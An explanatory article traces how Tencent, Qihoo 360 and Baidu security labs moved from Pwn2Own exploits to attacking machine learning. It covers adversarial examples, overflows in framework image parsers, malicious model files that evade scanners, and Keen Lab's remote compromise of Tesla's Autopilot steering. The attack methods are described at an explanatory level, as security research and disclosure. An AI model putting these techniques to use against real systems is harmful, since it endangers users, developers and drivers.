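# How Chinese corporate security labs moved from hacking to attacks on AI

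## The labs and the two kinds of attack they worked on

Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba are three of China's largest internet companies. Tencent runs the messaging service WeChat, Baidu runs a search engine and Alibaba runs a group of online marketplaces. In the 2010s all three employed security researchers, who break into software and devices to find weak points before criminals do. Some had the unusual freedom to spend months on a browser, phone or car that their employer did not make. From about 2017, some of these researchers and colleagues trained in machine learning began to attack artificial intelligence (AI) as well. They started with the software that runs AI models, moved on to the camera images that the models process, and have lately turned to AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser or files. In 2019, in the best-known case, Tencent's Keen Security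 Lab published attacks on Autopilot, the driver-assistance system in Tesla's cars.

### Keen Team and the Pwn2Own contest

Keen Lab began as Keen Team, an independent group in Shanghai. Its most prolific member was Wu Shi, a mathematics graduate of Fudan University who hunted for software flaws in his spare time. *A Glimpse Of The Life Of Chinese Hackers* (2016), a profile on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, describes how he made a living from it. In August 2007 the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of flaws, wrote to him about one he had found in a Microsoft system, and by the end of the year it had paid him $20,000. An ordinary report brought two or three thousand dollars, and he sold about ten a year. Microsoft's headquarters noticed him too and asked Wang Qi, who was setting up the company's security response centre in China, to find him. Wang later persuaded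 him to join a team that would make a legal living from such work. Of 64 flaws that Apple patched on the iPhone in June 2010, Wu had found 15 and Apple's own staff six.

Keen Team's chief operating officer told a Chinese newspaper in April 2014 that it had eight core members, and that half the team had studied mathematics and half had come from Microsoft, as The Hacker News' *The Keen Team* (2014) reported. James Fang, a co-founder, earned a degree in information security at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and worked for Microsoft before Keen Team, according to his speaker's biography, Black Hat's *Jiahong (James) Fang*.

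The team became famous through Pwn2Own, a contest held since 2007 alongside a security conference in Vancouver. Contestants attack browsers, operating systems and other common programs with all the latest updates installed, so flaws that the maker has already fixed won't work. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and contestants need one that the maker does not yet know about, called a zero-day. They also need an exploit, a method or program that uses the vulnerability to make the system do what the attacker wants.

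At the 2014 contest Keen Team broke Apple's Safari browser in 20 seconds and Adobe Flash in 15. But those times measure only how long the finished exploits took to run. Chen Liang, who worked on both, said he had spent the two months beforehand shut in a rented room studying the code. Two years later Apple fixed two Safari flaws shortly before the contest, which made the team's preparation useless. Chen and his colleagues went back through all their material, one of them sleeping in the office, and on the third day found that Apple's video rendering program miscalculated when two jagged edges overlapped. Chen was still writing the exploit on the plane to Vancouver.

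The prize money is a rough measure of how quickly Chinese teams came to dominate. *From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024), a report from the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, compiles the results for the four years in which those teams competed most heavily. The last column totals the report's figures for Keen Team and Tencent's teams.

| Year | Chinese teams won | All contestants won | Chinese share | Keen Team and Tencent won |
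|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $115,000 | $850,000 | 13% | $115,000 |
| 2015 | $235,000 | $557,000 | 42% | $125,000 |
| 2016 | $315,000 | $460,000 | 68% | $182,500 |
| 2017 | $665,000 | $833,000 | 79% | $350,000 |

Most of the rest went to Qihoo 360, a Beijing antivirus company whose Vulcan team first entered in 2015 and which took first place in 2017. The shares partly reflect how many teams the companies sent. In 2014 Keen Team won all of the Chinese prize money. In 2016 Tencent entered three teams, one of which failed to hack Flash, and in 2017 Chinese teams took the top five places, three of them for Tencent. The rise from 13% to 79% therefore reflects corporate investment at least as much as individual skill. Keen Lab also won $215,000 at Mobile Pwn2Own, a separate contest for phones, in Tokyo in October 2016 (Leng, 2016, *Chinese hackers win US$215,000 for cracking Google Nexus, iPhones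 at global competition*). The run ended in 2018, when Beijing barred Chinese researchers from such contests abroad.

### How Tencent organized its labs

Tencent founded Xuanwu Lab in 2014, before it had Keen Team. Yu Yang, better known among hackers as Tombkeeper, led the lab. He had trained as a doctor and then worked at the Chinese security company NSFOCUS. Xuanwu looked for vulnerabilities in web applications and mobile devices, and between 2017 and 2020 it reported more zero-days to Microsoft and Apple than any other Tencent lab.

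Accounts differ on when Keen Team joined Tencent. TMTPost reports that Wu Shi's group joined in early 2015. Benincasa places the takeover after the 2014 contest in one passage and after the 2015 contest in another. Tencent Keen Security Lab's own page gives January 2016 as its founding date. These dates may mark different steps. Tencent first invested in the team, and in 2015 staff from Tencent's antivirus product, PC Manager, competed jointly with it. Tencent may have set up the lab under its present name only after that.

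In 2016 Tencent grouped its labs into the Tencent United Security Laboratory in Shenzhen, the research division of its security business. The number of labs is uncertain. Benincasa estimates between seven and ten, and two pages of Tencent's website each listed seven, but only four names appeared on both. Besides Xuanwu and Keen, the labs included Zhanlu Lab, founded in 2016 to find vulnerabilities and study attack and defence, and Tianma Lab, which worked on satellite networks. The joint laboratory's declared field was already broad enough to include self-driving cars and AI, and Zhuque Lab, also part of Tencent, later worked on AI agents.

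Tencent had practical reasons to pay for this work. Keen Lab said that Tencent would use the lab's research widely in its products, and that the lab's work on connected devices and vehicles would support the company's "Connect Everything" strategy. In the interview *Bra Asks Tombkeeper*, Yu Yang told the entrepreneur Sam Ng, a former Tencent manager, that about 60% of Xuanwu Lab's work directly served Tencent's business and mostly stayed out of sight. The other 40% was for society at large and was easier to see. If the split was similar at the other labs, their published attacks are the smaller part of their work.

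Researchers at Baidu and Alibaba spent less time on winning contests. Baidu's X-Lab did longer-term security research for a company that was developing self-driving cars and selling image recognition as a cloud service, so its staff had their employer's own AI models close at hand. Other security staff at Baidu worked on crime. One of them, Hai Yang, studied fraud and helped the police trace criminal gangs, according to the conference archive InfoconDB. The work of Alibaba's security department was closer to Yang's than to X-Lab's. Chen Shuhua, one of its directors, told TMTPost that it dealt every day with what Chinese security people call the black industry, the trade in stolen data, malware and online fraud. Its staff fixed vulnerabilities, but they also had to stop merchants from faking orders. Attackers on a marketplace often use the system exactly as designed but give it false information.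 Experience with them is useful background for studying attacks on AI, which work in much the same way.

### The red hackers

Many of the people who built these labs learned to hack before there was a security industry to employ them. In *Before Vegas*, Benincasa (2025) traces the "red hackers", or Honkers, who met in online forums from the mid-1990s and attacked foreign targets they saw as hostile to China. He summarised this history in *The 40 'Red Hackers' Who Shaped China's Cyber Ecosystem*, a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank. Groups such as the Green Army and the Honker Union drew thousands of users and fought "cyber wars" with hackers in the United States, Taiwan and Japan between 1998 and 2001. Universities offered few security courses, so members taught themselves, often by probing real systems.

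The hacker groups broke up in the late 2000s. Their leaders quarrelled, student members graduated and needed jobs, and in 2009 a change in the criminal law made unauthorized intrusion and the distribution of hacking tools crimes. Some of the most skilled members founded companies such as NSFOCUS and Knownsec. Others helped build security teams at Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, and some went to work for firms that spied for the state. Funding for security grew after 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance made security a national priority in China.

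The RUSI commentary counts the leaders of both Keen Lab and Xuanwu Lab among the forty most influential red hackers, but doesn't name them. The connection is easy to believe for Xuanwu Lab, since Yu Yang came from NSFOCUS. Yuan Renguang, the head of Zhanlu Lab, also came from NSFOCUS, which he had co-founded. The connection is less obvious for Keen Lab, whose founders had sold security flaws to an American buyer and worked for Microsoft. The red hackers' way of working probably influenced the labs more than these personal ties did. The red hackers believed that nobody can defend a system without knowing how to attack it, and they learned on real targets because they had no others. The company labs kept that belief, but they bought the phones or cars they attacked and told the manufacturers what they had found.

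### Breaking the program

The classic exploit makes a program write data outside the memory reserved for it. Suppose a program asks for a name and reserves 16 bytes of memory, called a buffer, to hold it. The programmer assumed that no name would be longer and didn't check the length. On a typical 64-bit computer, the next 8 bytes hold some bookkeeping, and the 8 after that hold the return address, where the processor will continue once this part of the program finishes. If an attacker enters a "name" of 32 bytes, the first 16 fill the buffer, the next 8 overwrite the bookkeeping, and the last 8 replace the return address with one the attacker has chosen. When this part of the program finishes, the processor jumps to that address and runs whatever instructions it finds there.

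On a current phone or browser this would rarely be enough. Operating systems load programs at random addresses, so the attacker does not know where to jump, and they block the execution of memory meant for data. A modern exploit therefore tends to chain several vulnerabilities. One reveals an address, another gives control of the browser, and a third lets the attacker out of the browser's restricted environment. The usual goal is root access, which means full control of the operating system. Apple's iPhone software, for example, has an application layer, a system layer and a kernel at the core, each with more privileges than the one before, and an attacker has to get past the first two to reach the kernel.

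Each step in the chain involves behavior the programmer did not intend, and in principle a programmer can identify the faulty line and fix it. In the example above, the fix is a single check on the length of the name.

### Making the model wrong

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer, often with little change visible to a person. Christian Szegedy, then at Google, and colleagues described the effect in image-recognizing neural networks in 2013. The program performs the calculations its developers intended, without crashing or having its memory overwritten, but its answer is wrong.

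A very simple model shows why this is possible. Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness *x* between 0 and 1, and a model that multiplies each brightness by a weight *w* learned in training and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀₀ + *b*

Here *b* is a constant. If *s* is positive, the model answers "stop sign", and if it is negative, "no stop sign". Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and a certain photograph scores 1.5. The attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. This is about 5 steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, and few people would notice. Each of the 10,000 changes lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Together they lower it by 2, from 1.5 to −0.5, so the model now answers "no stop sign". Random noise of the same strength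 would hardly move the score, because its effects would mostly cancel out.

Real networks have many layers and no single weight for each pixel. The attacker uses the gradient instead, which gives for each pixel the direction and the rate at which a small change would make the answer worse. In the simplest version the altered image is

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

where *L* is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is when the right one is *y*, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. More careful attacks take many small steps of this kind and recompute the gradient after each.

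The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters and can compute the gradient directly, using the same procedure developers use to train the network. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. The attacker can still estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and watching the score, but for the small image above this takes about 10,000 queries for a single step. Better search methods need fewer. The search is harder if the model returns only a label and no score, and a company that sees thousands of near-identical images may well block the account.

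A transfer attack avoids most of these queries. The attacker builds the adversarial example on one model, typically a freely available one, and uses it against another. This can work because models trained for the same task on similar data often make similar mistakes. It can also fail, and the attacker usually cannot tell in advance whether it will.

Developers also can't fix a model by adding a missing check, as they might with a software bug. They can retrain it with adversarial examples among the training images, which helps against similar attacks but may make it somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. However, the attacker gains much less from an adversarial example, which produces one wrong answer, than from an exploit that ends in root access, which gives control of the whole machine. The harm from a wrong answer depends on what the rest of the system does with it, and is slight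 in a photo album.

The same system can also be vulnerable to both kinds of attack. A model runs inside a framework, a software library such as TensorFlow or Caffe, and ordinary code has to open and unpack an image file before the model can process it. An attacker can exploit a buffer overflow in that code just as in any other software.

### What a hacker could bring along

Researchers who had spent years working on browsers and phones could still use much of their skill. One useful skill was reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. A company that sells a device containing a neural network does not normally publish how the device crops and scales the camera image before the network receives it, or what the network's output numbers mean, so researchers have to work this out from the machine code. Another was instrumenting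 a running system, which means hooking into its functions, copying out its memory, and replacing the camera image with their own.

Hacking skills can change which kind of attack is possible. A car or a phone is a black box only until its owner can get inside. A team with root access can copy the model's files, work out their format and then run a white-box attack on a system whose maker never released it. Without an exploit, an academic group would be limited to querying the model or transferring attacks from another one, however good its mathematics. This is the main reason to expect former contest hackers to contribute to a field that university researchers had started.

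Optimization was not part of a hacker's usual skills. An attacker builds an adversarial example by minimizing a function under constraints, and has to choose what to minimize, how large each step should be and what to do when the search gets stuck. Hackers do have their own search method, fuzzing, in which they feed a program masses of malformed input and wait for a crash. But a crash gives mostly yes-or-no feedback, while a model's score moves a little with every change to the input, and the attacker uses those movements to guide the search.

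Statistics is perhaps the bigger gap, because it concerns what counts as success. At Pwn2Own a team had 15 minutes and three tries, and one working run was enough to win, so a hacker used to contests would not have had much reason to think about statistics. One photograph that fools a model proves much less, because the attack may fail from another distance or in different light. The researcher therefore has to report how often the attack works and on how many trials. Nine successes in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

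The labs already had some relevant background. By December 2016, the daily digest of security news from Xuanwu Lab (2016) had a heading for machine learning, though the entry under it collected resources on using models for security work, not yet on attacking them. A decade later the interest had shifted, and in February 2026 Tencent Xuanwu Lab published on a threat to the software supply chain when AI agents write code. Keen Team's mathematicians presumably found the new material easier than most, although a mathematics degree is not the same as experience in training networks. Yu Yang did not think unfamiliar fields were a problem for his lab. He mentioned a project on fast chargers for which some of the team had never worked with hardware before they joined. After a while they reported that they had failed, and he had to point out that they had succeeded.

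## Bugs in machine learning software, 2017

The first Chinese company researchers to attack AI looked for bugs in the software rather than weaknesses in the mathematics of the models. In November 2017, researchers from two American universities and Qihoo 360, Tencent's rival at the Pwn2Own hacking contest, reported that they had searched AI software for the kind of memory errors that contest teams look for in browsers. A month later, Tencent's Blade team announced a flaw in TensorFlow, Google's free machine learning framework.

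### What Qihoo 360 found

*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined the popular frameworks TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch. Qixue Xiao and Deyue Zhang worked at Qihoo 360, Kang Li at the University of Georgia, and Weilin Xu at the University of Virginia. Li later went to Baidu.

A developer who builds an image classifier with one of these frameworks writes the application and trains the model. The framework supplies the ready-made parts of the network and relies largely on third-party libraries for jobs such as opening image files. Most of the code is in the framework and these libraries, which developers seldom look at.

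| Framework | Lines of code | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow 1.2.1 | more than 887,000 | 97 Python modules |
| Torch7 | more than 590,000 | 48 Lua modules |
| Caffe 1.0 | more than 127,000 | 137 libraries |

The dependency figures aren't quite comparable, because the researchers counted system libraries for Caffe and imported modules for TensorFlow and Torch.

They found the flaws with ordinary bug-hunting methods, mainly fuzzing. Fifteen of the flaws received a number in CVE, the public register of known vulnerabilities. All fifteen are in the frameworks' dependencies rather than their own code. Eleven are in OpenCV, an image-processing library that Caffe and the chosen version of Torch both use. The two that the paper lists under TensorFlow are in numpy, which handles arrays of numbers, and wave.py, which reads sound files. For twelve of the fifteen, the paper lists only a crash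 or a denial of service, which means the program stops working. The other three are overflows, which can sometimes let an attacker do more than stop the program.

The numpy flaw, for example, allows a denial of service. One of the library's functions pads an array in a loop that repeats until it has added enough padding. If the array is empty, a variable that controls the loop becomes negative and the loop never ends. The researchers used specially made sound files to hang a popular sample program for classifying city noises.

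An attacker who wants to change the classification needs a flaw that makes the program write to the wrong part of memory. OpenCV's code for reading BMP pictures had one. The attacker could use it to overwrite the classification stored by the application or to make the program skip the model. Xiao and colleagues describe both as possible but don't report having done either.

They did take control of a program, using another flaw in the same BMP code. A BMP picture with few colours contains a palette, a table in which each colour takes four bytes. A field near the start of the file gives the number of colours. OpenCV reserved 256 × 4 = 1,024 bytes for the palette, but it copied as many colours as the field specified, without checking that the number was at most 256.

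If an attacker writes 1,000 in that field and supplies 1,000 "colours", OpenCV copies 4,000 bytes into a space for 1,024. The remaining 2,976 bytes, which the attacker chose, overwrite whatever comes next in memory. If they replace an address that the program is about to write to, the attacker also controls where the next write goes and can go on to redirect the processor. Xiao and colleagues made an image that did this to a sample classifier supplied with Caffe. It gave them a remote shell, a command line on the victim's computer operated from another machine.

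This attack happens while OpenCV is opening the file, so it does not involve the neural network and works equally well however good the model is. Checking the number of colours would help, but retraining the model would not.

The demonstration targeted a sample program rather than a product, and the researchers don't say whether the operating system's usual memory protections were switched on. The attacker also needs a way to deliver the file. They could upload it to a cloud service that accepts pictures, but they mostly couldn't deliver it through a camera wired straight to the computer, because the camera produces the image data itself. Xiao and colleagues accept that such closed systems are safer, but add that if the camera sends its pictures to a server, an attacker could work out the protocol and send malformed data to the server directly.

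Fuzzing also worked much better on the file-reading code than on the models. A modern fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of a program and varies them further. In a neural network, almost every image goes through the same calculations, so the fuzzer gets little guidance and can miss even a simple division by zero.

### Are bugs stronger than adversarial examples?

Ten months earlier, Stevens, Hong and colleagues at the University of Maryland had adapted fuzzing to look for wrong answers, a method they called steered fuzzing (*Summoning Demons*, 2017). They started with a photograph in which OpenCV's sample program detected a face. They changed the program so that it exited quietly when a file crashed the image reader and crashed deliberately when it found no face. By searching for crashes, the fuzzer would now find images in which the program missed the face. After 10.1 million altered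 versions, it produced a picture that Google Photos displayed properly but OpenCV garbled, so the program found no face. The method worked in all five trials.

The group found seven bugs in all. One was in Malheur, a program that sorts malware into families by its behaviour. A single crafted archive file could overwrite the program's data on samples that other people had submitted, causing Malheur to put them in the wrong family.

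Stevens and colleagues argued that such bugs allow "strictly more powerful" attacks than adversarial examples do. An adversarial example changes only the attacker's own input, while the Malheur bug let the attacker alter everyone's. Their attacks also didn't depend on what the model had learned, and worked on the first attempt. The Qihoo 360 paper later provided the best support for this view, because an attacker with a remote shell can replace any answer the model gives to any user and can copy the model.

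"Strictly" is too strong, however, because a strictly more powerful attack would work wherever an adversarial example works, and this one doesn't. Someone who can only put a sticker in front of a camera can't control the header of an image file. The attacker also needs an unpatched bug in the version the target runs. Once the maintainers patched Malheur and the archive library it used, the attack on other people's samples stopped working, whereas no single patch removes adversarial examples from a model.

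The experiments were also easier than a real attack would be. Stevens and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the source code, which is realistic for open-source libraries but not for most products. For the Malheur exploit, they turned off the random placement of programs in memory, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to find the right address. The success "on the first attempt" came after 10.1 million tries on their own copy. The detector missed the face after OpenCV had garbled the picture, so its output may have been reasonable for the input it received. A system with a different image reader would have been safe from that picture, but any system that used the same version of OpenCV could have been at risk, whatever model it ran.

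The maintainers' reaction is a better reason to take these bugs seriously. Three bugs that allowed code execution or denial of service received CVE numbers. Bugs that only caused wrong answers did not, and maintainers marked many of them as won't-fix. A bug that nobody intends to fix may be more useful to a patient attacker than a more serious one that is fixed in the next update.

Xiao and colleagues wrote that Stevens and colleagues at Maryland had not found or released any vulnerabilities that OpenCV's developers confirmed, but the Maryland group reported that the maintainers had acknowledged three. Whichever account is right, the Maryland paper made the general argument first, and the Qihoo 360 paper demonstrated it more convincingly.

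### Tencent's announcement about TensorFlow

Tencent's Blade team worked largely on connected devices. Hu Po, a Tencent security director who also led the team, wrote in his slides *IoT + AI + Security = ?* that Blade had helped Amazon and Xiaomi find and fix serious flaws in their smart speakers. In December 2017 Blade said it had found a significant flaw in TensorFlow while reviewing the code.

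Yang Yong, whom the press named as Blade's head, said that if developers used the vulnerable component to program a robot, a hacker could probably control the robot through it. TechNode (2017) reported his claim that in an application such as face recognition, a hacker could take full control of the system, steal the developer's model and invade users' privacy. Dou (2017) reported in *Tencent Security Squad Finds Flaw in Google's AI Platform* that Blade also pointed out that developers used TensorFlow for speech recognition and autonomous driving, and called the possible consequences unimaginable. The team had sent Google the details and asked it to change the code.

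Neither article quotes a reply from Google, but TensorFlow's published security advisories show that its developers accepted Blade's findings. The seven oldest advisories all credit Blade. The effects listed in the table below come from TensorFlow's advisories and from public vulnerability databases, including OSV's *CVE-2018-21233* (2020) for the BMP flaw and OSV's *CVE-2018-10055* (2019) for the configuration file.

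| Where the flaw was | Effect | Last affected version |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated (entry without a number) | Reads memory out of bounds | 1.4 |
| GIF image reader | Crash | 1.5 |
| BMP image reader | Reads memory out of bounds, may reveal its contents | 1.6 |
| Converter for TensorFlow Lite models | Crash, possibly runs the attacker's code | 1.7 |
| Reader for a checkpoint's meta file | Reads memory out of bounds | 1.7 |
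| Old version of the Snappy compression library | Copies between overlapping areas of memory | 1.7 |
| Reader for a configuration file | Crash, or reads other parts of memory | 1.7 |

Neither article identifies the flaw that Blade announced in December. It is most likely the one without a number, because version 1.4 was current at the time and the next version no longer had the problem.

An out-of-bounds read can leak whatever is in memory, which might include part of a model or a user's data, so Yang's warnings about theft and privacy were plausible. But it doesn't give an attacker control of a robot, which he also described.

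One of Blade's later findings comes closer. Developers use a converter to prepare models for TensorFlow Lite, the version for phones and other small devices. A malformed model could crash the converter or cause a buffer overflow that might let an attacker run code, according to Snyk's *Buffer Overflow Affecting tensorflow package* (2019). However, Snyk lists only versions from 1.5.0 on as affected, and Google had not yet released 1.5.0 when Blade made its announcement. The code would also run on the developer's computer, so to reach the robot, the attacker would still have to tamper with the software that the developer later installs on it.

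The official severity scores don't help much in judging these claims. OSV's *CVE-2018-8825* (2019) gives the converter flaw, which might let an attacker run code, 8.8 out of 10. Tenable's *CVE-2018-7575* (2019) gives the checkpoint flaw a higher score, 9.8, which is normally associated with complete takeover, although the description in GCVE's *GHSA-mw6v-crh8-8533* (2019) establishes only an out-of-bounds read. Part of the difference comes from assuming that the checkpoint attack needs no action by the victim, but somebody has to load the checkpoint.

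### How a model file can act as a program

Yang's claim of full control is more plausible for an attack that needs no bug. A TensorFlow model consists of a set of parameters, which developers often store separately in a checkpoint, and a graph, which lists the operations to carry out and how they connect. Most of the operations are arithmetic, but some can read and write files, send data over the network or start other processes. An attacker could publish a model that classifies pictures correctly and also copies the user's private files to a server.

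TensorFlow's developers did not treat this as something to fix. In an earlier version of their security policy, they told users to treat models as programs and to run untrusted ones only in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can access. They considered it a vulnerability if matrix multiplication let someone run arbitrary code, but not if the operation for writing files wrote a file.

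Even a model's parameters can be dangerous. The policy gives the example of a graph with a harmless branch and an unsafe one, in which a stored variable decides which one runs. Whoever supplies the checkpoint sets that variable and can trigger the unsafe branch without changing the graph. In the same policy, the developers compared TensorFlow to a programming language such as Python, in which a careful author can write a secure program but a bug in a library may still undermine it. Their example was the numpy flaw from the Qihoo 360 paper.

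TensorFlow's current policy defines vulnerabilities more precisely. The developers consider it safe to process untrusted files in a few formats, including PNG, BMP, GIF and WAV, and they treat a flaw as a vulnerability only if it appears in a use they have described as safe. Running an untrusted model is not one of those uses. By this standard, the BMP and GIF flaws that Blade found would still count, but those in the checkpoint reader and the Lite converter probably would not.

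This position is defensible because patching cannot make a general-purpose program harmless. But it leaves the risk with users, many of whom download a model much as they would a picture. *AIModel-Mutator* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a talk by Baidu's security staff that lists Kang Li as a contributor, compared online collections of models to app stores. Unlike phone users, who know that an app is a program, people who download a model may not realize that it is one too.

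### Model files and frameworks since 2017

The search for framework bugs soon became routine. TensorFlow's security advisories are numbered up to 200 for 2021 and 170 for 2022. Of the 20 for 2023, 15 credit Qihoo 360's AIVul Team. Most of the flaws cause crashes, like the majority of those in the 2017 paper. A few are more serious. In one, a crafted TensorFlow Lite model could make the program write outside an array and, under certain conditions, let the attacker write anywhere in memory, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3148*. The AIVul Team also reported that flaw, which TensorFlow's developers fixed in version 2.8.0.

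Attackers can often put their code in the model file instead of exploiting such bugs. Keras, a popular tool for building TensorFlow models, has a "Lambda" layer that can hold any code. The CERT Coordination Center warned in *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) that an attacker could add malicious code to a well-known model and redistribute it to users of Keras versions before 2.13.

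Attackers can also exploit pickle, a format in which many Python programs save models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and a program that loads the file carries out those instructions, including any that an attacker has added. *AISecMatrix*, an online catalogue of attacks on AI, includes a harmless demonstration in which loading a model saved with the PyTorch framework also opens the computer's calculator.

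In 2025, eight years after Blade's warning about Google's code, AI software from Blade's parent company, Tencent, had flaws of the same general kind. Zero Day Initiative's *Tencent Hunyuan3D-1 load_pretrained Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a Tencent AI model whose loading function did not properly check the data it received. An attacker who got a user to open a malicious file or web page could run code with root access. Zero Day Initiative, which had once bought Wu Shi's reports, published similar advisories the same month on Tencent's HunyuanDiT, HunyuanVideo, NeuralNLP-NeuralClassifier, MedicalNet and FaceDetection-DSFD. Tencent has issued updates for all six.

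Replacing pickle with a safer format removes one route of attack, and companies including Tencent have built scanners to catch malicious models. Tencent's Zhuque Lab scans AI infrastructure for known weaknesses. But a scanner that looks for foreign code can miss an attack that uses only the framework's own functions. *My model is malware to you* (2025) presents one such attack, TensorAbuse. Its researchers found 1,083 TensorFlow functions that remain in a saved and shared model, and they built attacks from functions that access files and send messages over the network. The model collections Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub and the scanner ModelScan detected none of the attacks.

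## How Keen Lab broke into Tesla's driving computer, 2016 to 2019

Keen Lab spent more than two years breaking into Tesla's cars by ordinary hacking before it published anything on the company's AI. A Model S contains several computers on an internal network. One runs the central touchscreen, which includes a web browser. Another, the APE, runs Autopilot. A third, the gateway, links this network to the CAN bus, over which the control units for the steering, brakes, doors and lights exchange short messages. The lab first found a flaw in the browser, then looked for a way from there to the rest of the car.

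### The first remote attack, 2016

In September 2016 the lab announced that it could remotely control an unmodified Model S, whether the car was parked or moving (Tencent Keen Security Lab, *Car Hacking Research*, 2016). Three of its researchers, Nie, Liu and Du, later explained how in *Free-Fall*.

The researchers first had to get the car to open their web page. Tesla ran a Wi-Fi hotspot called Tesla Guest at its body shops and charging stations, and many cars had saved it and would reconnect automatically. A fake hotspot with the same name could send the browser to the researchers' page. They thought a phishing link or a mistyped address could do the same over the mobile network. Tesla, however, told Reuters that the attack worked only while the browser was in use and the car was in range of a malicious hotspot, as The Next Web (2016) reported.

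The browser used an old version of WebKit, the software at the core of Apple's Safari, which the team knew well from Pwn2Own. Two flaws in it let a web page run the attackers' code, and Keen Team had discovered one of them years earlier. Writing the exploit was still hard because the researchers had no copy of Tesla's browser to study and no way to debug it.

At this point they controlled only the browser, which the operating system blocked from most of the computer. But the kernel was a very old version of Linux with a flaw that had been public since 2013. They used the flaw to gain root access to the central display and switched off the restrictions.

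The last obstacle was the gateway, which accepted new software if the file's checksum was correct. A checksum is a number calculated from a file's contents. It can be used to detect accidental damage but not tampering, because anyone who changes the file can calculate a new one. This let Keen Lab install its own version of the gateway's software and send any message to the CAN bus, even while someone was driving.

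Nie and colleagues used this to open the trunk of a moving car. They also put the stability control unit into a maintenance mode at low speed, which left the driver without power assistance for steering or braking. In 2016 the lab did not yet steer the car itself.

Within ten days, Tesla sent out an update that fixed the flaws and added code signing, which is much stronger than a checksum. The manufacturer signs each file with a secret key, and the car is supposed to install only files with a valid signature.

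### From the browser to the Autopilot computer

In 2017, Keen Lab got past Tesla's code signing. Tesla patched the new flaws that July, according to Tencent Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017). The lab showed a video of the attack that summer but did not explain it until August 2018, in its talk *Over-the-Air* (2018). People call this the 2018 attack, but it worked on software from 2017.

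The attack again began in the browser. Tencent Keen Security Lab's slides, *How we Remotely Compromised the Gateway, BCM, and Autopilot ECUs of Tesla*, describe a use-after-free flaw, in which the browser freed a piece of memory but went on using it. Before the browser used that memory again, the attackers could fill it with their own data. This let them read and change the browser's memory and run their own code, but only with the browser's rights.

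Tesla had meanwhile fixed the well-known kernel flaws, but the lab found a new one in Nvidia's program for managing graphics memory. The flaw let an attacker choose a number in the kernel's memory and repeatedly lower it by one. The kernel keeps a table with the address of the code that handles each kind of request. The researchers lowered one of these addresses by 16, which sent the kernel to instructions they could use to take over. This gave them root access to the central display, and from there they could attack the gateway and the APE.

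Keen Lab bypassed the gateway's signature check without breaking the cryptography, by adding a space to the start of a file name. When the gateway restarted, it ran new software from its memory card if it found a file with a particular name. It blocked anyone from giving a file that name without a valid signature. A name with a space in front passed as a different name, but the file system dropped the space when it stored the file. The gateway's start-up code checked only the file's checksum, so the unsigned software could run.

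The APE had a small web server and an updater that took commands from other computers on the internal network. One command was meant for setting up cars in the factory, but it also worked on the APE. It let the attackers choose which file the web server handed out, and they chose one containing a password. The password let them run commands on the APE as root.

This last flaw existed for less than a month before Tesla fixed it in mid-2017, so few attackers could have used it. But it shows how much the APE relied on the central display being safe. The APE helps to steer the car, and it took commands from the display, which also opens web pages.

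### Steering with a gamepad

Tencent Keen Security Lab's next study, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), used a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The earlier way into the APE no longer worked on this software, but the lab gained root access through another flaw, again using the updater. Tesla fixed that flaw in release 2018.24.

According to a summary by Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla replied that it had fixed the "primary vulnerability" in updates in 2017 and 2018, before the lab reported the research. The 2017 update can't have closed the flaw that still worked on version 2018.6.1, so Tesla was probably also counting its fix for the earlier attack. In its Chinese summary, the lab also calls the flaw a known one.

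With root access, the researchers could study how the APE steers the car. Its main processor receives the camera images and runs the neural networks. A program called cantx turns the resulting decisions into messages for the rest of the car and sends them to a smaller chip on the same board, named LB for "lizard brain". LB passes them to the chassis CAN bus, which connects to the electric power steering that turns the wheels.

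A steering message is four bytes long. The first two bytes contain the desired angle. The third contains a counter, which goes up by one with each message, and a code that indicates whether the APE is requesting control of the steering. The fourth is a checksum. Once the researchers had worked out this format from the machine code, they could write valid-looking messages with any angle.

Sending these messages to LB did not work, which Tencent Keen Security Lab attributes to the counter, a timestamp and a second, redundant CAN line. The real cantx program was still running and sending its own messages, so a forged message would easily have the wrong count or time. The redundant line presumably lets the car notice a command that arrives on only one line.

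The team therefore stopped competing with cantx and changed it while it was running. They added code at the function that completes each steering message. This code inserted the attackers' angle while cantx still supplied the correct counter and timestamp, so the rest of the car received a message from the right program, in the right order and at the right time.

To demonstrate this, the researchers connected a gamepad by Bluetooth to a phone or similar device, which turned the gamepad's movements into steering messages. The altered cantx program regularly fetched these messages over Wi-Fi or the mobile network. The APE sent back the current steering angle so the device could calculate the next one. The effect depended on what the car was doing.

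| Driving mode | What the attackers could do |
|---|---|
| Parked | Steer without limits |
| Shifted from reverse to drive | Steer at about 8 km/h |
| High speed, adaptive cruise control on | Steer without limits |
| Adaptive cruise control off | Affect the steering "by one chance" |

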